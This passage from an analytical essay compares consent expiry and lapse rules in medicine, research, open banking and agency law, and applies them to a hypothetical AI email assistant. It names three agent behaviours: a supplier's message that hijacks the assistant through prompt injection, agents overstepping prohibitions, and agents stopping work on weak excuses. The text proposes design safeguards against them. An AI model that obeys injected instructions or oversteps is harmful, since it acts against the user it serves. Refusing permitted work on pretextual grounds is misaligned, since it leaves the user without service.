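The Havasupai are a small tribe who live in the Grand Canyon and have very high rates of diabetes. Starting in 1990, researchers from Arizona State University took blood from about 200 members. The members understood that the research was about diabetes, but the consent form described a study of the causes of "behavioral/medical disorders". Scientists later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancestral migration.

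Members found out in 2003, when one of them, Carletta Tilousi, attended a doctoral presentation at the university. The migration research was especially painful because it contradicted the tribe's belief that its people originated in the canyon. The tribe sued, and in 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members and return the remaining blood. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether the consent had covered the later studies.

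The geneticist who led the work said that the donors had given permission for wider genetic research. Her argument relies on the form's wording, which covers behavioural or medical disorders, and schizophrenia is certainly one. On Dougherty's account of scope, though, the form is only part of the evidence of what the donors agreed to. The researchers had come to a community worried about diabetes and talked to its members about the disease, and English was a second language for many of them. It is therefore doubtful that the donors had agreed to the schizophrenia research. The migration study is hard to fit even under the form's wording.

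A time limit might have helped here, but only indirectly. If the researchers had needed to go back to the tribe after five years, someone would probably have asked what the blood was being used for. But some of the disputed research could have taken place within those five years, whereas a clearly stated purpose would have protected the donors from the first day.

The case also shows why a researcher shouldn't be the only one to decide whether a new use is harmless. Studying the stored blood again posed no physical risk to the donors. The harm came from what the results meant to them, which a geneticist could easily miss.

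### What happens when researchers ask again

Researchers often object that going back to donors is slow and that too many will drop out. *Glad You Asked* (Ludman and colleagues, 2010) reports how many participants agreed when a Seattle study of ageing and dementia went back to them. The researchers wanted to put participants' existing genetic and health data into a federal database, which the original consent had not mentioned. They asked 1,340 participants for permission, and 1,159 (86 percent) agreed.

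The team then surveyed 365 of those who had said yes. Ninety percent thought it very or somewhat important that the researchers had asked their permission. Sixty-seven percent said it would have been unacceptable just to notify them, and 40 percent said the same about an opt-out, under which the researchers would have gone ahead unless the participant objected. Most of these people were happy to share their data but still wanted to decide, so a high rate of agreement doesn't mean that asking was unnecessary.

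The 86 percent is probably close to the best researchers can hope for. The participants belonged to a long-running study whose staff already knew them and could reach them. A biobank that wrote to donors it last saw fifteen years ago would lose many more, because people move or die. The survey also left out everyone who hadn't agreed, and they may have felt even more strongly about being asked.

Dynamic consent is meant to make it easier to ask participants for permission again. *Dynamic consent* (Kaye and colleagues, 2015) describes an online system through which participants can see how researchers are using their samples, receive requests about new studies and change their choices. One participant could give broad consent and rarely log in, while another could ask to approve each study. Participants use the same system to tell researchers they have changed their minds, which comes close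 to meeting the GDPR's requirement that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it.

In *Broad consent versus dynamic consent in biobank research*, Steinsbekk, Myskja and Solberg (2013) prefer broad consent with independent review, in which researchers go back to donors only if something important changes. They worry that the frequent requests in dynamic consent will make people treat each one as routine, and that responsibility will move from ethics committees, which can examine a study properly, to participants who have a few minutes to read a summary.

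The proposal for broad consent depends on independent review. Biobanks have ethics committees that can turn down a bad study even if every donor has signed a broad form. Someone who gives an email assistant broad permission usually has no similar safeguard, unless a separate program checks the assistant's actions. The success of broad consent in medicine therefore does not support an unlimited "always allow".

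### Permissions that run out

Fixed time limits are more common in finance. Open banking lets customers share their bank account data with other companies, such as budgeting apps. In the UK, customers originally had to log in again with each bank every 90 days to keep the data flowing. In 2022, the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the industry, changed the rules so that the app asks customers every 90 days whether they still agree, and must stop collecting their data if they don't confirm.

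The regulator made the change partly because firms reported that the old process was driving customers away. The EU kept the login requirement but, from July 2023, extended the period to 180 days. Both changes suggest that frequent renewal has drawbacks, although the firms that complained had a commercial interest in fewer interruptions.

The number of customers who drop out at renewal is hard to interpret. Some no longer want the app, so the time limit has worked. Others miss the renewal message or give up partway through renewing, and lose a service they still wanted. A person whose budgeting app stops updating may not notice until she has overspent. To tell the two groups apart, a company would have to check how many people reconnect soon afterwards or ask those who left why.

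In October 2024 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule that limits a company's authorization to collect a customer's financial data to one year. The company can ask her to renew. If she doesn't, it must stop collecting, and it may keep or use the data it already has only where reasonably needed to provide what she asked for. The rule also limits purpose, so a company can collect only what it reasonably needs for the product, and targeted advertising doesn't count as part of the product. The Bureau began reconsidering the rule in 2025, and that October a federal court in Kentucky barred the Bureau from enforcing it in the meantime.

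Permission can also expire after a period of disuse instead of on a fixed date. Since Android 11, Google's phone system has withdrawn sensitive permissions, such as access to the camera or location, from apps that the owner hasn't opened for a few months. She can grant them again the next time she opens the app. Google later extended the feature to older versions of Android. This approach avoids most of the trouble with 90-day renewals, because people who use an app regularly never see an extra prompt and the permissions that disappear are mostly ones that nobody would miss.

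Copying this for AI agents would need some care. On a phone, the clock depends on what the owner does, and an app can't restart it by running jobs in the background. An assistant that sends a morning email uses its permission every day, even if its owner has forgotten it exists. If each email restarted the clock, the permission would never run out. The clock should instead measure the time since Ana last dealt with the assistant herself.

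### What agents have

Researchers have studied how to grant permissions to agents far more than how to end them. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. Only 72 dealt with authority, meaning what permits a stored record to influence an action. The survey found methods for granting and checking permissions, but almost none for revoking them as circumstances change, letting them expire with age, or checking afterwards whether a permission was still current when the agent relied on it.

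The same is true of credentials. An assistant usually gets into a mailbox with a token, a string of characters that the email provider accepts in place of a password. Ding and colleagues point out that a token can keep working after the consent that justified it has ended. If Ana's permission expired in the assistant's settings but the token still worked, the assistant could still get into her mailbox without her permission. An end date should therefore apply to both the permission and the token.

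Permissions can also grow without anyone granting more. The survey describes how a preference for fast checkout, built up over many ordinary conversations, can turn into permission to make purchases without confirmation. Saving the purpose of each permission would make this drift easier to notice, provided the agent can't rewrite what was saved.

Withdrawing permission is also unreliable if the only record is in the agent's memory. In one study that Ding and colleagues cite, agents violated users' earlier corrections most of the time, even when the corrections were available to them. Another tested whether changing one stored fact also updated the entries that depended on it. The systems got 3 percent right on one type of task and 1 percent on another. If Ana says "stop sending email for me" in a chat, the software that controls the email tool should record it, because a note in the assistant's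 memory may have little effect.

The survey does describe a few exceptions:

- One design makes an agent's delegated authority expire shortly after the program that delegated it stops running, so the agent can't carry on after its operator has shut everything down.
- Another limits the number of times an agent can use a permission instead of the number of days. An agent can do a great deal in an hour, so a time limit that suits a person may be far too long for it.
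- A third cancels a saved permission if someone changes the definition of the tool that it covers. This is close to the Board's rule that consent ends when the processing changes considerably, except that software can detect the change by itself.

Other researchers tie authority to a single task, so it ends when the task does. The survey is meant as a map of the field, not a complete count. It covers published research but not commercial products, so some companies may do better than the literature suggests. Still, the rise in successful attacks that Zhang and colleagues measured shows that leftover approvals are a practical danger.

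It is less obvious how much an end date would reduce the danger. Suppose an assistant reads $n$ messages from strangers each day under a permission that lasts $T$ days, and that each message has the same small, independent chance $p$ of misleading it into a harmful act that the permission allows. The chance of at least one such act is

$$1-(1-p)^{nT}$$

With 50 messages a day and a chance of one in 10,000 per message, the risk comes to about 36 percent over 90 days and 3.4 percent over one week. These inputs are invented, and real attacks don't arrive evenly, but a short permission seems much safer unless Ana renews hers every week without thinking. After thirteen renewals, the assistant has read about as many messages as under one 90-day permission, so the total risk is about the same. An end date reduces this risk only when someone lets the permission lapse, or narrows it when asked to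 renew.

### Ana's permission with a date on it

Suppose that on Monday the assistant had asked Ana how long her permission should last, and she had chosen the end of the project, three months away. That date would deal with the problem that ConLeash left open. When the project finished and the meetings stopped, the assistant would lose its permission to email the team, even if by then Ana had forgotten about it or left the company, or the team included people she had never met.

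The end date would not help on Thursday, because the permission would be only three days old and all three emails would fall well before it expired. Even a one-week limit would be too long. To expire before the assistant read the supplier's message, the permission would have to last only hours or less, and Ana would again have to confirm her meeting notes every time.

A stated purpose would work better, because the contract and the honest reply about the invoice would both have to wait for her. She would lose a few minutes on the reply, but she could stop the contract.

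The notes would still go out, even with a false account number in them, because they serve the purpose Ana gave and the permission hasn't expired.

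## Judging whether changed circumstances end a permission

An end date can also cut off a decision that its maker still stands by. In *Advance Decisions*, the barrister Ruck Keene (2026) describes the case of XB, a patient with motor neurone disease who could communicate only by moving his eyes. XB decided in advance that doctors should withdraw life support once he lost that ability. The form recording his decision came from the internet and had a box marked "valid until", with a date in it. The health authority investigated how XB had made the decision and then went to court, where the hearing finished the day before the decision would have expired. By then XB could no longer make a new one. The judge found that a professional had filled in the box without discussing it with XB, so his decision had no time limit.

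English medical law and the American law of agency both have rules under which an earlier decision stops counting when circumstances have changed in a way that would have mattered to the person who made it. A rule like that could end Ana's permission in response to the supplier's message on Thursday, which no practical end date would do. But someone has to work out what would have mattered to Ana, and her assistant may be badly placed to do it.

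### Refusals that no longer fit the patient

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which covers England and Wales, separates the validity of an advance decision from its applicability. Validity depends on what the patient has done since making the decision. Under section 25(2), the decision is no longer valid if she withdrew it while competent, later gave someone else the power to make the same choice for her, or did anything else "clearly inconsistent" with it remaining her fixed decision (section 25(2)(c)).

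The decision applies only if the treatment is the one she named and any circumstances she specified are present. Even then, section 25(4)(c) makes it inapplicable if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the present situation includes something she did not anticipate and that would have affected her decision.

In an example from the Act's official Code of Practice, Mr Moss, who is HIV positive, refuses antiretroviral drugs in advance because he doesn't want to be a guinea pig. Five years later he is seriously ill and keeps losing consciousness, and the drugs have improved greatly. His doctors and his partner agree that he might have decided differently if he had known about the improvement, so the doctors treat him. The passage of five years would not be enough by itself to set aside his refusal. A change only in the drugs' packaging would have been just as unforeseen, but Mr Moss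 would presumably still have refused them.

Before the Act, judges had to develop the rules themselves. *Revisiting Advance Decision Making Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005* (Heywood, 2014) describes the best-known case, HE v A Hospital NHS Trust (2003), in which a Jehovah's Witness had signed a detailed, witnessed refusal of blood transfusions. Two years later she needed a transfusion to survive. By then she had become engaged to a Muslim, but she had never withdrawn the refusal. Her father asked the court to let the hospital treat her.

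The judge, James Munby, accepted that an adult's competent refusal stays binding after she loses competence, a principle that the case note *HE v Hospital NHS Trust and Another* quotes. But he allowed the transfusion. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *Advance Decisions* (2012), he held that she had revoked the refusal by rejecting the faith it was based on. He added that even if she had not revoked it, there was considerable doubt whether it still applied, and he had to resolve any doubt in favour of keeping her alive. He also held that nobody can make an advance refusal irrevocable, or insist that only a written revocation will count.

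Munby's treatment of doubt attracted criticism. He put the burden of proof on whoever relied on the refusal, and required clear and convincing evidence where life was at stake. Heywood objects that a challenger then needs to raise only a little doubt to defeat even a watertight document. The patient's document was recent and extensive, and it is hard to see what more she could have done to show that she meant it.

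Under the Act, her change of faith would probably come under section 25(2)(c). The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* use a former Jehovah's Witness as their example of inconsistent conduct. The court might well reach the same result, but her father would have more to prove. In *Re PW (Jehovah's Witness)*, a later case about blood transfusion, Poole (2021) put the burden on the hospital that wanted to override the refusal. He also said that only arguably inconsistent conduct isn't enough.

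That patient, Mrs W, was 80 and had dementia and severe anaemia after internal bleeding. She had refused blood in writing in 2001, "under any and all circumstances". Poole heard the case by telephone overnight and decided that the refusal was no longer valid. In 2020 Mrs W had given her children power to make decisions about her health care, except for life-sustaining treatment, without mentioning blood. She had later asked a hospital to remove a do-not-resuscitate notice from her records, again without mentioning blood. She had also told a doctor that she would accept clean blood if it would save her life, but refused it half an hour later.

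Some of this evidence is weak. Mrs W's children despised her religion, and Poole accepted that this might explain why she never told them about the refusal. He still counted her silence when she signed the power of attorney as inconsistent with the refusal. The "clearly inconsistent" standard seems easier to meet in an emergency than it looks in the statute. What she said to the doctor also raises the moral question of whether the wishes of someone who has lost capacity should count against her earlier ones.

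### Reading an instruction at the moment of acting

A doctor who finds an advance decision in a patient's file may never have met the patient. A legal agent usually has a continuing relationship with the person she acts for, called the principal, so the law expects more interpretation from her than from the doctor. DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, calls the agent an extension of the principal. The agent should interpret her instructions the way she reasonably believes the principal would want at the time she decides what to do.

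DeMott oversaw the drafting of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), an influential summary of American agency law. Under section 2.02, which the law-school casebook *Agency* (2025) reproduces, an agent may do what the principal asked for or implied, and anything necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. If the agent knows what the principal meant by an instruction, that meaning governs. Otherwise the agent should read it as a reasonable person in the agent's position would, given the circumstances she has notice of and her duty of loyalty.

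One of the casebook's examples resembles the trouble in Ana's inbox. Paul hires Adam to buy some first-edition gaming books and sign the contracts for him. The seller turns out to be Paul's enemy from junior high school, who has added a clause that would send Paul's old claims about bullying to arbitration. Adam's authority to sign an ordinary purchase contract hasn't ended, but it doesn't cover this one, because a reasonable person wouldn't think Paul's instruction extended to a clause like that.

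Under Section 3.09, authority an agent already has ends when circumstances arise from which she should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree to her acting. Suppose someone asks an agent to buy silver, and the price doubles overnight. The instruction covers the purchase as clearly as before, but the agent has good reason to doubt that her client still wants it.

A dramatic change in circumstances isn't always relevant to whether a permission still holds. In Williams v. Paine, which *Agency Interests Of State As Affecting Continuance* quotes, the US Supreme Court considered a power of attorney that an army lieutenant and his wife gave in 1859 for selling vacant land in Washington. The land wasn't sold until around the end of the Civil War. The court held that the outbreak of a war doesn't automatically revoke every agency, and that whether it does depends on the circumstances.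 The couple had wanted the money, and the taxes on the land were a burden, and the war hadn't obviously changed either fact.

The agent's knowledge matters too. Under the Restatement, a principal's revocation or an individual principal's death ends the agent's authority only when the agent has notice of it. Section 3.09 is slightly stricter, because it depends on what the agent *should* conclude. An agent who reads about the silver price can't keep her authority by choosing not to think about it.

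### New findings during a study

Under the US research regulation 45 CFR 46.116, researchers must, where appropriate, tell people when they enrol that they will hear about significant new findings that may relate to their willingness to continue. "May relate" is a low threshold, and a finding that meets it doesn't end consent. The participant gets the information and decides whether to continue.

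The Women's Health Initiative, a large American trial of hormone therapy, shows how a trial can respond when risks change after participants have consented. Its 2002 report covered 16,608 women who had taken either oestrogen with progestin or a placebo. In the spring of 2000, and again a year later, an independent monitoring board directed the trial to tell participants that it had seen more heart attacks, strokes and blood clots, and that the overall balance of risks and benefits was still uncertain. The board stopped this part of the trial in 2002, when the harms clearly outweighed the benefits.

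The women couldn't have noticed the change, since each knew only about her own health. The trial also kept most of its staff from knowing who was taking the hormones. A separate group that wasn't treating anyone was responsible for spotting the change in the combined results.

| Rule | What has changed | How much it must matter | Who has to see it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental Capacity Act, 25(2)(c) | The patient's words or conduct | Clearly inconsistent with a fixed decision | Whoever challenges the refusal must show it | The refusal is no longer valid |
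| Mental Capacity Act, 25(4)(c) | Something the patient didn't anticipate | Would have affected her decision | Reasonable grounds must exist | The refusal doesn't apply |
| Restatement, 3.09 | Any circumstances | The principal would no longer agree | The agent should conclude it | Authority ends |
| 45 CFR 46.116 | Significant findings during the study | May relate to willingness to continue | The researchers | The participant hears and decides |

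### Ana's three emails

The Restatement's rules cover agents that are persons, so they apply only by analogy to Ana's assistant, which isn't one. They still suggest what to check before each email: whether Ana foresaw the change, whether it would have affected her decision about this email, and whether the assistant knows about it or should.

In the invoice example, the supplier really has changed its address, and Ana would still say yes to the reply. She didn't foresee the change, but she wants the supplier to get its answer, and it can't at the old address, so her permission still holds. But the assistant knows about the new address only from the message. A careful secretary would ring the supplier on the number she already had. Until the assistant can do something equivalent, it doesn't have reasonable grounds to believe that the supplier has moved, and it should hold the reply.

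Even if Monday's permission did cover the contract, Ana hadn't imagined that a stranger's message would determine where it was sent. She would almost certainly want to know before it went out, so the permission shouldn't be enough under either country's rule. Adam's example suggests a simpler argument for the same conclusion, which is that even a broad instruction to sign or send things doesn't reasonably extend to any terms or address the other side has slipped in.

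The notes are a harder case because the answer depends on what kind of message this is, and the assistant can't reliably tell. Suppliers write all the time, so if Ana had pictured an ordinary supplier's message on Monday, she would have given the same permission. But she would have wanted some protection, even for the notes, if she had pictured a message that could take control of the assistant.

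Requiring a change to be unforeseen creates another problem. Ana may have seen a warning about hidden instructions when she first let the assistant send mail. Someone could then argue that she foresaw hostile messages, so a rule copied from section 25(4)(c) would leave her permission in place when one arrived, even if the warning was only a line of small print. One could describe the change more narrowly, as a stranger succeeding in steering her assistant, when Ana knew only that strangers might try. Section 3.09 of the Restatement is the better model for software because it applies whether or not the principal foresaw the change.

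While it's unclear whether a permission still holds, one option may be easier to undo than the other. Section 26(5) of the Mental Capacity Act lets doctors give life-sustaining treatment while a court considers an advance decision, since a patient who dies in the meantime can't benefit from the ruling. For most emails, the option that can be undone is waiting, because the assistant can still send the email later. But some emails have deadlines, and an assistant that holds a tender until Monday may lose Ana the job.

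### When the one who should notice has been misled

The doctors in these cases could be mistaken about what a patient wanted, but nobody had interfered with their ability to think about it. Adam can see that the arbitration clause is suspicious partly because he knows who wrote it. A language model that reads the supplier's message may lose track of who wrote it, as Ye and colleagues found. If the assistant treats the stranger's sentence as Ana's, it will process the new address as her instruction and not as a change in circumstances.

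The law of agency has no rule that quite fits this case. An agent's authority ends if she dies, and it can end if she turns against her principal, for example by embezzling from him. But an embezzler knows she is being disloyal, whereas the assistant might be working for an attacker while every step of its reasoning describes loyal service to Ana.

Section 3.09 can still lead to the right legal answer, because it depends on what a reasonable agent would conclude. A reasonable person who had read the same message, and knew that the supplier had sent it, would stop before sending the contract. So the assistant's authority may have ended even though the assistant carries on. A court could reach that conclusion a year later, which would help Ana recover her losses, but the contract would already have been sent.

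An attacker can also invent a change. A false message that the project has been cancelled might persuade the assistant that it no longer has permission to send the notes. A false reason to stop usually does less damage than a false reason to continue. In this case it would be a nuisance, but Ana's colleagues would soon ask where their notes were. For some tasks, stopping could do more harm.

The hormone trial suggests a better arrangement. The monitoring board could judge the change because it had information that the clinics lacked and was not running the treatment. For Ana, the equivalent would be a check outside the assistant, with access to what the assistant has read and where that material came from. If the check started by asking the assistant whether anything had changed, the assistant's confusion would affect the result.

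### How well anyone can predict what she would say

Even an honest and careful judge has to guess what someone would have wanted, and medical researchers have measured the accuracy of such guesses. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and their surrogates, mostly relatives, predicted their answers. Across 2,595 pairs and 19,526 paired responses, the surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than others, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

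The last result is surprising, and comparing people who happened to talk with people who didn't can mislead, but a randomized trial points the same way. In *Advance Directives as Acts of Communication*, Ditto and colleagues (2001) recruited 401 outpatients aged 65 or over, each with a surrogate. Some patients completed an advance directive, and some also discussed it with their surrogate. Neither step made surrogates significantly more accurate than those who had no directive. Written instructions seem less useful than people expect when a reader has to apply them to a new case.

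The patient's answer can also change. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 59 articles. Preferences were more often stable among hospital inpatients and seriously ill outpatients than among older people without a serious illness. Refusals of treatment were generally more stable than requests for it. The studies measured stability in such different ways, and over such different periods, that the reviewers couldn't combine the results into one figure. If the same pattern held for software, an old refusal would be a better guide than an old approval. This is only a suggestion, because choices about life support differ greatly from choices about email.

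*Android Permissions Remystified* (2015) provides closer evidence from phones. Wijesekera and colleagues gave 36 people phones that recorded how often apps used protected information such as location, and collected 27 million data points. Android users at that time accepted an app's whole list of permissions when they installed it, so the participants had already agreed to these uses. In interviews afterwards, at least 80 percent of them said they would have liked to block at least one request, and overall they wanted to block more than a third of requests.

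Android later began asking users the first time an app wanted a particular kind of access and reusing that answer for later requests. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), Wijesekera and colleagues tested this approach with 131 people in daily life. They built a classifier to predict a person's answer from her past decisions and the current context, and prompted her only when the prediction was uncertain. The classifier was right 96.8 percent of the time and made about a quarter as many errors as reusing the first answer, which implies that a first answer was wrong about later requests roughly one time in eight.

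One in eight is tolerable for a single request, but apps make requests constantly. The first often comes while the person is using the app for something obvious, such as finding a restaurant on a map. The same app may ask for her location again that night, when the phone is in a drawer. Ana's Monday permission has the same weakness, because meeting notes were the most harmless thing the assistant would ever send.

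Researchers have begun to do the same for AI agents. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked people which data an agent should be allowed to share in various situations, and trained a model to predict their decisions. People's answers depended on the context but were fairly consistent within it, and people often agreed with one another. The model's predictions were 85.1 percent accurate overall and 94.4 percent accurate when its confidence was high. With no record of a person's earlier choices, accuracy was 66.9 percent, but one to four earlier answers improved it noticeably.

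How useful such a figure is depends on the cost of a mistake. Let $q$ be the chance that a predicted yes is wrong, $H$ the harm if the agent acts on it, and $c$ the cost of interrupting the user to ask. Acting without asking is worthwhile only if

$$qH < c, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad H < \frac{c}{q}$$

If $q$ is 5.6 percent, which is the error rate of the confident predictions, $H$ must be less than about 18 times $c$. Suppose answering a question takes Ana half a minute. The assistant should then rely on the prediction only when a mistake would set her back less than about nine minutes. Sending the notes to one colleague too many might be that minor, but sending the contract to a stranger wouldn't be. The calculation is rough because the published error rate combines wrong approvals with wrong refusals.

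Predictions of what someone would agree to are much less reliable when an attacker is involved. The people in these studies were answering questions about situations that the researchers had described accurately. If the supplier's message has falsely convinced the assistant that the new address belongs to Ana's lawyer, the assistant may ask a predictor whether Ana would send a contract to her lawyer. The predictor's answer would be yes, which is probably correct for that question. Average accuracy is also a poor guide to the cases an attacker would choose, since he will look for the ones where the prediction fails.

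The evidence doesn't rule out lapse rules. Unlike Mrs W, Ana can answer her surrogate's questions. The assistant, or the software around it, only needs to recognize that her answer about the contract is no longer obvious, which is easier to get right than predicting what she would say.

### Using a change as an excuse

Nobody anticipates everything, so a doctor who dislikes a patient's refusal can nearly always find something the patient didn't foresee. Ruck Keene gives the example of a patient who has lost capacity and starts asking for the treatment she refused. Someone could argue that section 25(4)(c) applies because she never anticipated feeling this way and it would have affected her decision. He warns that this argument comes "perilously close" to replacing the patient's autonomy with paternalism. It would let doctors disregard a refusal whenever the patient later seemed to regret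 it.

The Act gives doctors some reason to treat a patient when they are unsure whether a valid and applicable refusal exists, because they can be liable for treating only if they are satisfied that one does.

English law tries to limit the abuse. Anyone who questions an apparently good advance decision has to give reasonable grounds. A hospital in doubt should go to court promptly, and in Re AB (2025), Poole said that the power to treat in the meantime is no reason to delay. Ruck Keene would count a doctor's doubts as genuine only if she had taken steps to investigate them and could document those steps. Ignoring a refusal can also be expensive. One hospital trust paid £45,000 to the family of Brenda Grant after giving her artificial nutrition and hydration for 22 months against her advance decision.

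These limits work only if the case reaches someone neutral. In Mrs W's case, a judge examined the hospital's argument, though in the middle of the night. An AI agent that decides its instructions no longer apply will usually act on that decision before anyone else sees it.

But the objection has less force against permissions than against refusals, because when an advance refusal lapses, the doctor may do something she couldn't do before. If Ana's permission lapses, her assistant loses the right to send email, which wouldn't help an agent looking for a way around its instructions.

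An agent might gain a lot if a prohibition lapsed. Suppose Ana has told her assistant never to send contracts outside the company, and a message claims that a deal will collapse unless one goes out within the hour. She didn't foresee the emergency, and it might well have affected her decision. But if prohibitions could lapse for that reason, an attacker could invent an emergency to get around her instruction. Agents can also overstep without an attacker, as those tested by Zhang, Li and colleagues did under ordinary pressure. So an agent that judges that circumstances have changed should be able to suspend a permission but never a prohibition, which only Ana should be able to lift.

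Under this one-way rule, when a real emergency happens while Ana is on a plane and can't be reached, the assistant will sometimes stick to a prohibition that she would gladly have lifted. She can reduce this risk by writing exceptions in advance or naming a colleague who can decide.

An agent can also use changed circumstances as an excuse to stop. A human agent might cite them to avoid a tedious job, and a company might prefer its assistant to refuse anything that could lead to a complaint. Ana's permission would then fail whenever it was inconvenient for somebody else. Ruck Keene's demand for documented investigation would help. If the assistant holds an email, it should tell her straight away which one and what changed, so that she can see when the reasons are poor.

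Ana could also abuse the rule. If a contract she wanted on Thursday looked like a bad deal by Friday, she might claim that her permission had lapsed before the assistant sent it. The Restatement makes this difficult, because under section 3.09 a lapse depends on what the agent should have concluded when it acted. According to DeMott, a principal's advance consent can still bind her to a deal within its scope even if she would by then prefer to get out.

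## When earlier wishes conflict with later ones

Mrs W refused all blood in writing while she was competent. Later, when she had dementia, she told a doctor that she would accept clean blood. Anyone treating a patient like her has to choose between what she wanted then and what she seems to want now. Philosophers have argued about that choice since the 1980s, mostly using dementia as the example. Their arguments matter for Ana because she may have set limits on her assistant long before Thursday, and Thursday's message may appear to lift them.

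### Dworkin's case for the earlier choice

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that an earlier choice can bind even when the patient now wants the opposite. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) first asks why others should respect ordinary adults' decisions even when those decisions are bad for them. A common answer, which he calls the evidentiary view, is that people usually know their own interests best. He rejects it because the right to decide also covers people who know they are acting against their interests, such as a smoker who would prefer to stop or a patient who gives up a treatment so that someone else can have it. He prefers the integrity view, that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives around their own values, even if some do it badly.

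How much weight an advance decision carries depends on why autonomy matters. If it matters because people know their own interests, an advance decision carries little weight, since people are not good judges of what will suit them in a condition they have never been in. An advance decision carries a lot of weight if autonomy matters because people shape their own lives. A woman who refuses in advance to have her life prolonged if she develops dementia is deciding what kind of life she will have led. Dworkin calls her right to do this "precedent autonomy".

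Dworkin then has to explain why the latest wish shouldn't always be followed, as it usually is. Suppose a Jehovah's Witness signs a document refusing blood even if he later begs for it, and then does beg. If he is competent, Dworkin thinks the doctors should give him the blood. But suppose the accident that made the transfusion necessary has also deranged him, and once he recovers he will be appalled to have had it. Dworkin thinks that giving him the blood would then violate his autonomy. The man's current wish doesn't explain the difference, because he wants the blood in both cases. Regret doesn't explain it either, because Dworkin would treat the competent man even if he was sure to regret it the next day. The remaining difference is that only the competent man can still change his mind in the sense that matters.

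Dworkin accepts that the results are harsh. A patient with severe dementia may plead for treatment that he refused years ago, and his right to autonomy would require the doctors to withhold it. They might treat him anyway, out of humanity or for some other good reason, but they would be acting against his autonomy. Dworkin also limits precedent autonomy to people who made a decision about the situation they are now in, so a family's belief that their father would have hated it isn't enough.

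Dworkin's 1993 book *Life's Dominion* adds an account of what the patient stands to lose. It distinguishes experiential interests from critical interests, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains. Experiential interests concern how life feels, such as whether a meal is enjoyable. Critical interests concern whether what a person cares about comes true, even if the person isn't there to notice. If a sailor cared about preserving his wooden boat, other people can still look after it for his sake when he is dead. Similarly, a woman who dreaded the indignity of dementia has an interest in avoiding it even after she has forgotten the dread. She may by then enjoy gardening and music, but Dworkin holds that the interests she chose while autonomous are still her most important ones.

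The whole argument depends on four premises:

1. Autonomy protects a person's control over the shape of her life as a whole.
2. Serious dementia takes away her capacity for autonomy, so nothing she wants afterwards can revoke her decision.
3. Her critical interests still matter, and matter most, after she has forgotten them.
4. She is the same person before and after.

### Where his critics disagree

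Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, objected in 1986 that a decision about a patient's care can affect only the patient's present and future, so there is no point in serving interests the patient no longer has. The sailor's boat is a fair reply, but a woman enjoying her garden has present interests to weigh against her past ones, and a boat has none. The example shows that past interests can count for something, but Dworkin needs the stronger claim that they outweigh the patient's present interests.

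Dresser's later position is more moderate. In *Dworkin on Dementia*, Dresser (1995) argues that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, Dresser (2018) adds psychological evidence that people often overestimate how much illness or injury would reduce their well-being, and that many who become disabled adapt better than healthy people expect. Someone who has never had dementia may therefore be refusing a life she would have liked.

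Dworkin could answer that he never relied on people knowing their future interests. This answer works only for some patients. If a woman refused treatment in advance because she thought dementia degrading, however happy it might make her, she made no mistake about the facts. But if she refused because she expected to be miserable, she was probably mistaken, and her refusal resembles consent from someone who was badly informed. A form that records only the refusal won't show her reason.

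The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska denies that dementia always removes the capacity for autonomy. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), she also disputes Dworkin's claim that patients with dementia can no longer form critical interests. Her encyclopedia entry on advance directives explains that Dworkin's idea of autonomy combines the ability to value things with the ability to act on those values in a complicated world. In the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease, a patient may forget what she was doing a minute ago but still believe that family ties matter and that helping others is good. She can't run her own life, but Jaworska thinks her surrogate should help her live by the values she still has. If she once prized independence above everything and now cares mainly about her family, the surrogate should act on her concern for her family.

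This seems right for many patients, but it requires doctors to make a difficult judgment. A patient who asks for her daughter every afternoon may value the relationship, or she may be frightened and want company. The legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin avoids this difficulty by setting a lower threshold. On her view, any patient who can still make choices and exercise her will has a claim to have both protected. A defender of Dworkin would reply that a passing preference matters much less than a conviction.

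For patients who can no longer value anything, Jaworska would weigh the interests behind the earlier wish against the patient's present interests. If a woman had only a mild preference to die, perhaps to avoid complicating things for relatives she didn't much like, her present interest in staying alive should prevail. More controversially, Jaworska thinks this interest should often prevail even over a serious wish to avoid dementia, because a few years of dementia at the end can do only limited damage to the story of a successful life.

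*Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* is stricter than any of these critics, arguing that respecting someone's autonomy means honouring only the desires she has now. On this view, a sleeping woman's convictions still count because she still has them, but a patient with advanced dementia may have lost hers. Dworkin's deranged Jehovah's Witness is a problem for this view, unless he still has his faith and just can't access it. If he does, the example supports Dworkin less than it appears to, because the Witness will recover and the patients Dworkin's conclusion is about won't.

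### Whether she is still the same person

The objection from personal identity is that the person who signed the directive and the later patient may be different people. On one influential account, a person continues to exist only as long as her memories, character and other psychological features are continuous enough. If severe dementia breaks that continuity, the woman who signed the directive no longer exists, and her directive concerns someone else. Dworkin believes that identity survives even the most serious dementia, but he admits that if he is wrong he would have to abandon many of his conclusions.

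Other philosophers have tried to keep part of the earlier woman's authority without assuming that she survives. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock suggest that if the patient is no longer a person, her predecessor has something like a property right over what happens to her, much as people have a say over their own corpses. The comparison is uncomfortable because the patient, unlike a corpse, can suffer and enjoy things. Jeff McMahan accepts that the earlier woman and the patient may be the same individual, but thinks she should have less concern for her future self as the psychological connections between them weaken. He still favours the earlier self in a conflict, partly because he doubts that someone with severe dementia has a strong interest in continuing to live.

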